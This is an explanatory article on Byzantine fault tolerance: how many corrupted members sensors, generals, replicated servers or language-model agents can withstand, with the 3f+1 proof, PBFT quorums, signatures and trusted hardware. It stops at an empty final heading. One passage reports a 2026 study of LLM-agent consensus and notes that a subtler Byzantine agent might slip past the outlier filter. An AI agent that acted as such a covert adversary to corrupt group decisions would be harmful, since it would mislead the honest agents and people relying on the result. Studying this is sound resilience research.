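# Redundancy and resilience in collectives with Byzantine members: what fraction of corrupted agents a group can survive

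## What does it mean for a collective to withstand corrupted members?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group to keep doing its job while some of its members behave arbitrarily, such as by sending false and contradictory messages to the others. The group may consist of flight computers, database servers, robots, or programs in which a large language model decides what to do next. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the late 1970s, and much of their work concerns how many members can go wrong before the rest can no longer rely on the result. That number depends on what the group has to do, how its members communicate and how far their information overlaps. The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning more members, messages or information than the task would need if every member were honest.

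### Three sensors, one of them lying

Three sensors measure the temperature of one room and report to a single display. Sensors A and B work, and read 20.1 and 20.3 degrees. Sensor C is broken, or someone has tampered with it, and it may report any number. (Researchers call this lying, whatever the cause.) If the display shows the average of the three reports, C can move it to any value. For example, a report of 100 degrees moves the average to 46.8. If the display shows the median, or middle value, the result stays between 20.1 and 20.3 whatever C sends.

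A majority vote gives similar protection when the question has only a few possible answers, such as whether the room is above 25 degrees. A and B both answer no and outvote C. Voting on the raw readings would fail because two working sensors rarely produce exactly the same number, so engineers often take the median of inputs that don't match bit for bit. NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a collection of case histories, calls this method "mid-value select".

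Without the display, each sensor sends its reading to the other two, calculates the median, and runs its own heater, which should switch off at 20.2 degrees. C sends 0 to A and 100 to B. The median is then 20.1 at A and 20.3 at B, so A leaves its heater on and B switches its heater off. Both medians are good estimates of the temperature, but the group has still split. A yes-or-no vote can split the group in the same way when the temperature is borderline. If A's reading counts as "too cold" and B's as "warm enough", C can send "too cold" to A and "warm enough" to B, and each then counts a two-to-one majority for its own vote.

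A member equivocates when it sends different peers different messages about the same matter. In a group of three, comparing messages may not reveal who lied. Suppose C sends A the number 0, but B tells A that C reported 100. Either C sent two different numbers or B is misreporting, and A cannot tell which. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) used a three-processor case of this kind to build intuition before proving that guaranteed agreement requires more than two-thirds of the members to be honest, so a group needs at least four members to withstand one liar.

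### Where the problem came from

Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked at SRI International, which was developing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its processors had to synchronize their clocks, settle on a common value for each sensor input and agree on the results of diagnostic tests. Pease and colleagues write that the early design work "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would handle all three. In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport recalls that people generally believed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. He credits the SIFT team with formulating the problem before he arrived, Shostak with the four-processor solution and the impossibility result, and Pease with the extension to any number of faults. He says he contributed a version that uses signed messages.

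The name "Byzantine" came two years later, from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which recast the processors as generals camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport writes that he wanted the problem to get the kind of attention the dining philosophers puzzle had attracted by being told as a story. His generals were Albanian until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and Lamport moved the story to Byzantium.

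### The terms

An honest agent is a member that follows the agreed procedure, even if it is mistaken. A sensor that reads a fifth of a degree high is honest if it reports what it reads. In a crash fault, a member stops responding but never sends anything false. A Byzantine agent may deviate from the procedure in any way, including by staying silent, lying, equivocating (telling different members different things), colluding with other Byzantine agents, or following the procedure until deviating would do the most harm. The number of members is n, and the largest number of Byzantine members that the design must tolerate is f. The three sensors with a shared display have n = 3 and f = 1.

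The honest members know f, because the designer chose it, but they do not know which members are Byzantine and do not need to find out. Pease and colleagues required only that all honest members end up with the same list of everybody's values, and that the list show the value each honest member actually held. The entry for a faulty member can be anything, as long as it is the same on every honest member's list.

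Designers usually want three guarantees. Safety means that honest members never accept conflicting or invalid results. Liveness means that the group eventually produces a result. Validity means that the result depends on what the honest members proposed. Each guarantee is easy to provide alone, but it is hard to provide all three while f members work against the group. For example, heaters that never make a decision are safe but not live. Heaters preset to answer "20 degrees" always agree and always finish, but their answer ignores the readings.

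In the story of the generals, safety means that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and validity means that they obey the order their commander sent, if he is loyal. Lamport and colleagues point out that without validity, a few traitors could lead the loyal generals to act on a full set of "retreat" votes when every loyal general had voted "attack". Validity does not ensure that the plan is good, and Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad one. They argued that under majority voting a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither choice could then be called bad. This is reasonable if the generals have equal judgement, but less reassuring if an even split means that half of the honest members have missed something important.

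### Why assume the worst

The definition of "Byzantine" concerns only how a member behaves, although the word suggests treachery. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, list software bugs and operator mistakes alongside malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults in online services. Hardware can also cause them without any software error or attacker.

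On 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was being fueled for mission STS-124, one of its four general-purpose computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, which halted the countdown, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. According to NASA, none of the four was faulty. A diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, weakening some of the electrical pulses on the line. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some registered pulses that others missed, and the unit in effect sent them conflicting data. NASA adds that four computers would have been enough to tolerate this fault if the fault-handling procedures had been designed correctly.

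A designer who plans for arbitrary behaviour therefore doesn't need to foresee specific faults such as cracked diodes. But Lamport and colleagues thought protection against arbitrary malfunction "inherently expensive", and saw no way to reduce the resources it needs except by assuming something about how members fail, for instance that a computer may stop answering but will never answer wrongly. By their formula, the basic algorithm sends up to 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and up to 3,024 for ten generals with three. Later protocols are much more efficient, and Castro and Liskov built one fast enough for real services.

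When a group has more Byzantine members than its worst-case limit allows, some pattern of misbehaviour exists that will defeat it. Random malfunctions may never produce that pattern, but an intelligent adversary will look for it.

### What happens at f + 1

A guarantee that covers up to f Byzantine members gives no protection against f + 1. The median of three sensor readings is safe if one sensor is corrupted, but two corrupted sensors that report the same value can set the median to any value. Something similar happened without malice on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* records that one of the sensors measuring the angle at which air meets the wing stuck at 4.2 degrees, and that a second stuck at nearly the same angle, 4.6 degrees, a minute later. According to the investigators'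 explanation, reproduced in *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the flight control system had already rejected the third data unit, whose sensor had not stuck.

Replicated computer services can lose their guarantees just as abruptly when too many servers are corrupted. Li and Mazières, in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, consider a service that runs on four servers and tolerates one Byzantine server. An attacker who controls two can invent past operations, undo recorded ones and return any result to any user. If the service controls the door locks on a campus, that attacker can open every door and leave no trace in the logs.

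Li and Mazières argue that designers should decide what happens when more than f servers are Byzantine. Their own protocol keeps the usual guarantees up to f. Between f + 1 and 2f, it may stop working or let the attacker show different histories to different users, but it still prevents the attacker from forging user requests. How useful this is depends on the application. On the campus, someone whose access has been revoked might get into a room for a few more days. At a bank, a customer with $1,000 could withdraw it at one branch and then again at another. In railway signalling, two halves of the system could each control half of the trains, and the remaining guarantee would be almost useless.

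### Three jobs

The heater example runs together three jobs that need different amounts of redundancy.

One meaning is that the honest members still agree on a common value. With ordinary unsigned messages, tolerating f corrupted members takes at least 3f + 1 members in total, so a group needs four to withstand one liar. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the value is true. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty input device supplies a meaningless number, their algorithms can only ensure that every honest processor uses the same meaningless number.

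Agreement alone does not let a group compute a correct answer from information spread across its members. Suppose three sensors, A, B and C, are in separate rooms and must determine which room is warmest. Only C measures its own room, so if C lies, the others cannot recover that temperature by voting or exchanging messages. The members need overlapping information, and theorists call the precise condition 2f-redundancy. In a group of n members with up to f corrupted, the information held by any n − 2f honest members must determine the same answer as the information held by all the honest members. Lamport and colleagues made a similar practical point when they argued that missile defence needs several radars as well as several computing sites. Extra radars do not remove the need for agreement, since the honest computers must still use the radar data in the same way.

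Carrying out an action safely can take fewer members than agreeing on it. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues split a replicated service into one group of machines that agrees on the order of requests and another that executes them. The executing group needs only 2f + 1 copies of the service to tolerate f faulty ones, while earlier combined designs needed 3f + 1. This means it can tolerate faults in fewer than half of its members, instead of fewer than a third. At least f + 1 of the 2f + 1 copies are honest, and honest copies that process the same requests in the same order return the same reply. A user who waits for f + 1 matching replies will always get them, and can trust them because f faulty copies are too few to produce f + 1 matching replies on their own.

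Where stopping does no harm, f + 1 copies are enough to withstand f Byzantine members. The group acts only if all the copies agree, and since at least one is honest, a wrong action cannot pass. However, a single Byzantine member can block every action. Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, build on the same arithmetic by running f + 1 copies in normal conditions and starting more only when something fails. A service in a data centre can wait for the extra copies to start, but an aircraft in flight may not have time.

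### Three forms of redundancy, and what they cost

The most visible form of redundancy is extra members, who supply the votes. A second form is extra links. If A can hear B only through C, then C controls everything A learns about B, however many other sensors sit behind C. Lamport and colleagues likewise observe that if loyal generals can reach each other only through traitors, nothing can guarantee that they obey the same order. The third form is duplicated information, as when two or three sensors watch the same room.

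A group can have one form of redundancy and lack another. A hundred sensors that each monitor a different room form a large group, but none of their information is duplicated. If every room has three sensors and they all report through one relay, the information is well duplicated, but the relay still controls what anyone receives.

Protecting against corrupted members takes resources away from the group's work. Thirty sensors can watch thirty rooms with no protection, or ten rooms with three sensors each, which protects against one corrupted sensor per room. A copy that is checking an old result isn't producing a new one. Wood and colleagues call the cost of replication a major barrier to the commercial adoption of Byzantine fault tolerance.

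Each new member is also one more that can be corrupted. Under the one-third limit, groups of four, five and six all tolerate one Byzantine member. If every member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a group of four exceeds its limit about 5% of the time and a group of six about 11%. A seventh member raises the tolerance to two and lowers the risk of exceeding the limit to below 3%.

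## Why does guaranteed agreement fail once a third of the members are corrupt?

When sensor C sends different numbers to A and B, the two honest sensors can compare what they received and still not know who lied. This correctly suggests that three members can never withstand one traitor, but it isn't a proof. Lamport and colleagues told readers to be "very suspicious" of such informal arguments because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of results that were wrong. The comparison covers only one exchange of messages, while a proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those with more rounds or better questions that might expose the liar.

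### The theorem

In the generals' version, a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Safety means that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, and validity means that they follow the commander's order if he is loyal. Lamport and colleagues state that, for three or more generals who do not sign their messages, a procedure can guarantee both against up to f traitors if and only if n is at least 3f + 1. (With two generals, there is only one lieutenant, who can just obey.) The traitors must therefore make up less than a third of the group.

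The theorem assumes a reliable network in which every general can send messages directly to every other, messages arrive unaltered, and the recipient knows who sent each one and notices if an expected message fails to arrive. A traitor therefore can't block or alter messages between two loyal generals, or pose as one of them. Even so, three generals cannot withstand one traitor. The next section explains how signatures and unpredictable delays change this result.

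The proof is easier to follow for a version of the problem without a commander. Each member starts with an input of 0 or 1 and must eventually choose 0 or 1. All honest members must make the same choice, and if they all started with the same input, they must choose that input. Three members who could solve the generals' problem could also solve this version by taking turns as commander to announce their inputs, then choosing the majority of the three announced values. So if this version is impossible for three members with one traitor, the generals' version is too.

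### A ring of six

*Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) states that impossibility results are very hard to prove for ordinary sequential programs but feasible for distributed ones, partly because each participant acts only on local information. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) uses this reliance on local information in a short proof.

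Suppose a procedure works for three members, A, B and C, even if one of them is a traitor. It gives each member a program that determines what the member sends and what it finally chooses, based on that member's input and the messages it has received.

We now connect two copies of each program in a ring of six. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) labels them, in order around the ring, A0, B0, C0, A1, B1 and C1, where the digit is the copy's input. Each copy still has one copy of each of the other two programs as its neighbours, so it can't detect that it is in a ring of six rather than a group of three.

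The proof requires only that each of the six programs in the ring follow its instructions. It does not assume that they will reach agreement, because the procedure was not designed for a ring. Although the ring contains no traitors, each neighbouring pair behaves exactly like the two honest members of some three-member group with one traitor.

To B0 and C0, the rest of the ring looks like a single member A that behaves like A0 towards B and like A1 towards C. A traitor in A's place could produce this behaviour by running copies of the other four programs. It would feed B's messages to its copy of A0 and C's messages to its copy of A1, and send back whatever those copies produced. B0 and C0 therefore receive exactly the same messages as two honest members in a group of three with this traitor. Since both start with 0, the procedure must make both choose 0.

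The same reasoning applies to the next two pairs along the ring.

| Honest pair | How the traitor behaves | What the procedure must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| B0 and C0 | A acts as A0 towards B and as A1 towards C | Both choose 0 |
| C0 and A1 | B acts as B0 towards C and as B1 towards A | Both make the same choice |
| A1 and B1 | C acts as C0 towards A and as C1 towards B | Both choose 1 |

All three rows describe the same run of the ring, so each program makes only one choice. C0 must choose 0 because of its pairing with B0, and A1 must choose 1 because of its pairing with B1. But C0 and A1 must also agree with each other, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

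The argument holds for any number of rounds, any message length and any amount of computing power. Pease and colleagues had already proved the result for an unlimited number of rounds by constructing three message histories. A cannot tell the first history from the third, and B cannot tell the second from the third, so in the third A and B would have to record different values for C. The ring produces similar histories without writing out every message.

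The proof depends on the traitor being able to misreport what other members said. While A runs its private copies, it may tell C that B started with 1 when the real B started with 0. If B had to sign its statements and A couldn't forge the signature, this step of the proof would fail.

### From three members to any number

A larger group with the same proportion of traitors does no better. Suppose six generals had a procedure that withstood two traitors. Three generals could then use it, with each general playing two of the six parts. If one of the three is a traitor, he controls two parts. The procedure withstands two traitors, so the four parts played by the loyal generals would still reach agreement, and each loyal general could adopt the decision of his parts. Three generals would then withstand one traitor, which is impossible, so the six-general procedure cannot exist.

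The same method works for any group of three to 3f members, because the group can always be divided into three parts of at most f members each. For example, five generals with two traitors can be divided into parts of two, two and one. To distinguish the two procedures, Lamport and colleagues call the imagined generals Albanian and the three who simulate them Byzantine.

The limit holds even if the members only have to agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues considered loyal lieutenants who must attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander orders, and showed that this is just as hard as exact agreement. Suppose three generals could do it despite one traitor. The commander could then order an attack by sending the time 1:00 and a retreat by sending 2:00. A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50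 or later would retreat. A lieutenant who settled on a time in between would ask the other what he had decided and do the same, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times would differ by at most ten minutes, so one couldn't have 1:10 or earlier while the other had 1:50 or later. Three generals could therefore agree exactly on whether to attack despite one traitor, which the ring proof rules out.

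### Four generals can withstand one traitor

With a fourth general, a two-round procedure works. In the first round, the commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received. Each lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and he obeys the majority. If an order never arrives or there is no majority, he treats the order as "retreat".

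Suppose first that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. The lieutenants are all loyal and tell each other what they heard, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack. Lieutenant 3 has good reason to disobey his order, because if the commander were loyal, both of the other lieutenants would have to be lying, and there is at most one traitor. If the commander sends three different orders, the lieutenants all see the same three orders, find no majority and all retreat.

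Now suppose that the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat, and he may tell Lieutenant 2 something else. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 2, so Lieutenant 3's report makes no difference. Lieutenant 2 likewise hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 1, so both obey the commander.

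In both of these runs, Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. He can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, but attacking is right in either case. With only two lieutenants, each can receive one report of "attack" and one of "retreat". Each must then follow the commander's direct order, in case the commander is loyal. A lying commander can therefore order one to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will act differently.

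To agree on a full list of everyone's values, as Pease and colleagues required, the four members run the procedure four times, with a different member as commander each time. The runs can be simultaneous, so two rounds are still enough.

A second traitor makes relaying unreliable, because a traitorous lieutenant can tell different colleagues different things while the commander is also lying. Lamport and colleagues solve this by having each lieutenant relay his order as the commander in a smaller version of the same procedure, designed for one fewer traitor and run among the lieutenants alone.

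For example, seven generals can withstand two traitors. If the commander is a traitor, only one of the six lieutenants is. Four generals are enough to withstand one traitor, so the loyal lieutenants agree on what each lieutenant reported and all take the majority of the same list. If the commander is loyal, four of the six lieutenants are loyal, and their truthful reports form a majority. Lamport and colleagues prove separately that a loyal lieutenant's report gets through correctly even if both traitors are among the other five. The procedure for f traitors takes f + 1 rounds. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) credits Fischer and Lynch with the proof that no procedure can always finish in fewer.

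### How practical protocols count votes

Real services generally avoid this nested relaying because it requires far more messages as the group grows. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, usually called PBFT, for a service that runs on several servers. The servers must process requests in the same order, and they complete each step only after collecting enough matching votes. In a benchmark, a file service using PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard one running on a single server.

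PBFT signs its messages but still needs 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones, because it has to keep its records consistent on a network where messages may take any length of time. Castro and Liskov derive the number from what a server can safely wait for. Up to f servers may be faulty and never reply, so a server must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of the n servers. But the f servers that haven't replied may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies may have come from Byzantine servers. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f false ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

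The same inequality prevents two servers from reaching conflicting decisions. A set of votes large enough to settle a decision is called a quorum. Two quorums that each contain n − f of the n members share at least n − 2f members. When n − 2f is greater than f, at least one of the shared members is honest. An honest server never votes for two different requests in the same place in the order, so the two quorums can't have approved different requests for that place.

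With four servers and one traitor, a quorum has three members. Any two quorums share at least two servers, and at least one of those is honest. With seven servers and two traitors, a quorum has five members, and any two quorums share at least three servers, so at least one shared server is again honest.

Six servers cannot guarantee agreement if two of them are traitors. A quorum would have four members, so servers 1, 2, 3 and 4 could form one quorum and servers 3, 4, 5 and 6 another. If 3 and 4 are the traitors, they can vote for one withdrawal with 1 and 2 and for a conflicting withdrawal with 5 and 6. Both would pass, even though every honest server followed the rules.

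PBFT holds two such votes on each request. One server, the primary, proposes a place in the order for the request, and the others broadcast messages that support the proposal. Once a server has the proposal and 2f matching messages from others, at least 2f + 1 servers have supported the proposal, of which at least f + 1 are honest. The server then broadcasts a second message, called a commit, and carries out the request after collecting 2f + 1 matching commits and processing all earlier requests. The first vote prevents a lying primary from assigning the same place to two requests, and the second ensures that the order is kept if the servers replace the primary.

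This kind of counting predates PBFT. In the general procedure of Pease and colleagues, a member immediately accepts a value if a set of more than (n + f)/2 members consistently supports it. Any two such sets share more than f members, so they cannot support different values.

A group with f corrupt members needs only 2f + 1 members for an honest majority, although *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) roughly explains the 3f + 1 requirement as the need for one. In PBFT, the further f members are needed because a server can't distinguish a dead server from a slow one, and it may have to proceed without f honest votes. In the generals' problem, messages arrive on time, and the extra members are needed because a traitor can send each general a different message.

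### Redundancy pays in steps

Since f must be a whole number, a group of n members can tolerate at most (n − 1)/3 traitors, rounded down. The table shows this number and the resulting quorum sizes for groups of three to thirteen.

| Members (n) | Traitors tolerated (f) | Share of the group | Votes to wait for (n − f) | Smallest overlap (n − 2f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 | 2 |
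| 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 27% | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| 13 | 4 | 31% | 9 | 5 |

The number of traitors a group can tolerate rises only when the group reaches four members, seven, ten, thirteen and so on. Between those sizes, the share that can be corrupt falls, for example from 25% with four members to 17% with six. Overall, the share gets closer to a third as groups grow but never reaches it, so a group of 100 can tolerate 33 traitors.

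The members in between still increase the number of messages. In the two-round procedure, four generals send three orders and six reports, while six generals send five orders and twenty reports. Castro and Liskov likewise note that servers beyond 3f + 1 make their system no more resilient and slow it down, because the servers exchange more and bigger messages.

Extra servers can still help against milder faults. If six servers only need to tolerate one traitor, they can use quorums of four instead of five. Any two such quorums share at least two servers, at least one of which is honest, and the group can still form a quorum if the traitor stays silent and another server crashes. A group of only four servers could not handle both faults, because the two remaining servers would be too few for a quorum.

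### A limit on guarantees

The theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee against every possible adversary, so a procedure may still work in most situations that arise in practice when n is 3f or less.

The three heaters from the previous section, for example, are past the limit because one of the three is corrupt. But on a warm day, when A reads 25.0 degrees and B reads 25.3, C cannot cause a split, whatever it sends. Both medians stay between 25.0 and 25.3, far above the 20.2 degrees at which the heaters switch off. C can divide the group only when the honest readings fall on either side of that threshold.

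Graham and Yao calculated that three generals who can make random choices have at best a (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, probability of success against the worst possible traitor. In their procedure, the commander sends his order to both lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 follows it with a probability of 62% and otherwise does the opposite, then tells Lieutenant 2 what he has decided. If this matches the order Lieutenant 2 received, Lieutenant 2 follows it; if not, he sticks to the commander's order with a probability of 62%. A commander who sends conflicting orders divides the lieutenants only if both follow the orders they received, which happens 38% of the time. A serious drawback is that Lieutenant 1 also disobeys 38% of the time when all three generals are loyal.

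That figure assumes a traitor who can see the loyal generals' messages in each round before sending his own. If he has to send his at the same time as theirs, the best probability rises to two-thirds, a result that Graham and Yao credit to Karlin and Yao. The ring of six shows why it can't be higher. Whatever random choices the programs make, at least one of the three guarantees in the ring table fails in every run. The three probabilities of failure therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one is a third or more.

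A group with enough members can still fail to agree, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. Suppose four sensors exchange votes once and count them. Sensor A votes "too cold", B and D vote "warm enough", and the liar C sends "too cold" to A and "warm enough" to the other two. A counts two votes each way, while B and D count three to one for "warm enough". If a tie leaves the heater on, A keeps heating after B and D have stopped. Four members are enough to withstand one liar, but this procedure omits the round in which they compare what C told them. With that round, all three honest sensors would record C's vote as "warm enough" and stop heating together.

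Anand and Pappas found that some groups of language-model agents failed to agree even well below the one-third limit, while others kept agreeing above it once a filter removed the extreme proposals. They point out that their Byzantine agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter was bound to catch them, and that a subtler adversary might have got through.

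## Which assumptions move the one-third limit, and at what price?

The one-third limit applies both to the generals, whose messages arrive on time but are unsigned, and to PBFT, whose messages are signed but may arrive late. Other assumptions change the limit. For each set of assumptions, the table shows the smallest group that can tolerate f faulty members and the largest f for a group of 100.

| What faulty members can do | Limit on message delays | Smallest group | Largest f among 100 |
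|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, but never lie | Known | f + 1 | 99 |
| Stop, but never lie | Unknown, or holds only eventually | 2f + 1 | 49 |
| Stop, but never lie | None | No group is large enough | 0 |
| Anything; messages are unsigned | Known | 3f + 1 | 33 |
| Anything except forge signatures; one member broadcasts to the rest | Known | f + 1 | 99 |
| The same, but outsiders must trust the result, or every member has its own input | Known | 2f + 1 | 49 |
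| Anything, with or without signatures | Unknown, or holds only eventually | 3f + 1 | 33 |
| Anything except equivocate, because of trusted hardware; messages are signed | Unknown, or holds only eventually | 2f + 1 | 49 |
| Anything, and the group must normally decide in two message delays | Unknown, or holds only eventually | 5f − 1 | 20 |

A network is synchronous if every message arrives within a known time. If delivery time has no limit, no deterministic procedure (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement when even one member may crash. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) defined a case between these two in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In a partially synchronous network, either a limit exists but nobody knows what it is, or a known limit starts to hold at some unknown moment.

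### Members that only stop

If faulty members can only crash and messages always arrive on time, a member that misses a deadline must have crashed. The others can continue without it, even if only one is left, so f + 1 members are enough to survive f crashes. A main server with one backup works this way. But if the main server's message is merely late, the backup takes over while the main server is still running, and the two may accept conflicting requests even though neither has sent a false message.

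Dwork and colleagues reject setting a time limit and treating any member that exceeds it as faulty, because if the limit is too short, every member may soon count as faulty. The guarantee covers only correct members, so it would then apply to no one.

In a partially synchronous network, tolerating f crashes takes 2f + 1 members. Four servers can't withstand two crashes, as splitting them into two pairs shows. If the first pair both start with 0 and hear nothing from the second, they must eventually decide without it, and must choose 0 in case the second pair is only slow and also started with 0. Likewise, the second pair must choose 1 if both start with 1 and hear nothing from the first. Now suppose all four servers are running, the first pair starts with 0 and the second with 1, and messages between the pairs arrive only after both have decided. Neither pair can tell that the other hasn't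 crashed, so the first chooses 0 and the second chooses 1. A fifth server prevents this because the group can then wait for three votes, and any two sets of three servers share a member.

### Signatures, when messages arrive on time

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. With signatures, a lieutenant who claims that the commander ordered a retreat must show the signed order. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published a protocol that uses signatures to let one member broadcast a value to the rest despite any number of traitors. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog, explains the protocol by starting with a simpler attempt that fails.

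In that attempt, which allows for one traitor, the commander sends everyone a signed order in the first round, and each lieutenant forwards it in the second. A lieutenant who has seen exactly one order obeys it, and otherwise he retreats. If the commander signs two different orders in the first round, every lieutenant sees both by the end of the second, so they all retreat. But he can send nothing in the first round and give one lieutenant a signed order to attack in the second. That lieutenant has no round left to forward it, so he attacks while the others retreat.

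The remedy is to require that an order arriving in round k carry k different signatures, including the commander's. An order that arrives in the second round therefore needs two. With at most one traitor, at least one of the two signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone. With up to f traitors, the procedure runs for f + 1 rounds, so at least one loyal participant has signed any order accepted in the last round. A loyal participant who accepts an order earlier still has time to forward it.

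Three generals can now withstand one traitor, and two honest members among a hundred will agree with each other. But the value they agree on comes from the broadcaster. If 98 of the hundred are traitors, the broadcaster is probably one of them and can choose any value.

Two common requirements bring back the need for an honest majority. The first is that outsiders must be able to trust the result. A member knows in which round it received an order, but Decentralized Thoughts points out that the member cannot prove this to a client who was offline at the time. The client has to ask the members and accept an answer that f + 1 of them give, so at least f + 1 members must be honest.

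The second is that the members choose among their own inputs. Suppose four members must agree on a value, and if all the honest ones start with the same input, they must choose it. Two start with 0 and two with 1. If the second pair are traitors who only pretend to have started with 1, the first pair must choose 0. If the first pair are the traitors, the second pair must choose 1. When all four are honest, each pair sees the same messages as it would if the other pair were traitors, so the first pair chooses 0 and the second chooses 1. Signatures can't prevent this, because a member can sign a false statement about its own input.

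The protocol also depends on messages arriving on time, and late messages can break agreement even without a traitor. If a loyal commander's order to attack and the forwarded copy both reach one lieutenant after the deadline, he ignores them and retreats while his colleague attacks.

A stolen key does a different kind of damage. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, assume that colluding traitors can produce any message that carries only their own signatures. A traitor with a loyal general's key can add that general's signature too, so the victim counts towards f even if he follows every instruction. Suppose the commander in the two-round procedure is a traitor and has stolen one lieutenant's key. He can put both signatures on an order to attack and give it to a second lieutenant in the last round. A third lieutenant never sees it, and the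 two act differently. (One party that legitimately holds several members' keys likewise counts as several traitors if it turns.)

### Signatures, when messages may be late

In a partially synchronous network, signatures don't reduce the number of members a group needs. Dwork and colleagues prove this with a version of the argument about the two pairs of servers. Suppose some procedure lets three servers, A, B and C, withstand one traitor among them.

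If A and B start with 0 and C is silent, A and B must choose 0, since C may be a slow server that also started with 0. If B and C start with 1 and A is silent, B and C must choose 1. Now let A start with 0 and C with 1, and let B be the traitor. B acts toward A like an honest server that started with 0, and toward C like one that started with 1. The network delays every message between A and C until both have decided, so A chooses 0 and C chooses 1.

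B has forged nothing, because it signed every false statement as itself. Once A and C hear from each other, they can compare the two sets of signed messages and prove that B lied, but by then they have already acted. Like the ring-of-six argument, this one extends to any group of 3f or fewer members.

If enough members are honest, late messages can delay the decisions of a procedure designed for partial synchrony but can never make them conflict. Dwork and colleagues explain that any conflict would occur at some definite moment, after which the network could still start delivering messages on time. A procedure that allowed the conflict would therefore also fail in the partially synchronous networks it was designed for.

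### Hardware that prevents equivocation

B split the other two servers by sending them different messages. Some systems prevent this with a small trusted component in each server, such as a protected area of its processor. The component signs each outgoing message along with the next number from a counter that only goes up. *DuoBFT* (2020) explains that a server then can't send two different messages with the same number. If B sends A message 7 and then sends C a different message, the second one has to be number 8, and C won't accept message 8 until it has received message 7.

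A group of 2f + 1 servers can then tolerate f Byzantine ones, as long as the messages also carry proof of origin that one server can pass to another. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, by Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, proved that neither the counters nor transferable proof is enough alone when n is 3f or less and delays have no limit, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021). Digital signatures provide transferable proof. *uBFT* (2022) notes that arrays of message authentication codes, which are tags based on shared secrets, do not.

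The smaller group depends on the trusted component. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) points out that two quorums of f + 1 among 2f + 1 servers may have only a Byzantine server in common. This is harmless while the counter stops that server from voting for two conflicting proposals. If an attacker breaks the component, one server can split a group of three by voting for one proposal with the first honest server and for another with the second. A group of four without special hardware would tolerate the same server. *uBFT* recommends keeping the trusted part as small as possible because small, simple parts are less likely to have bugs.

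*Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) notes that an attacker who cannot alter what a program protected by trusted hardware does may still cut it off from the network, which threatens liveness but not safety. Trusted components also differ in strength. In *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, Ben-David and Nayak (2021) found that all the types they studied prevent equivocation, but only those built on shared memory also help members keep the network from splitting into isolated parts.

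Researchers disagree about whether using fewer servers is worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues argued that protocols with 2f + 1 servers have problems with responsiveness, safety and parallel processing, and that designers should instead use trusted components to speed up groups of 3f + 1. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) replies that the responsiveness problem is not specific to trusted components and that designers can fix it without adding servers. It also argues that the smaller groups use resources more efficiently, except in rare cases. For f = 1, the simplest case, *DuoBFT* reports that a protocol with trusted counters needs one fewer server and one fewer round of communication than PBFT.

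### Trading liveness for safety

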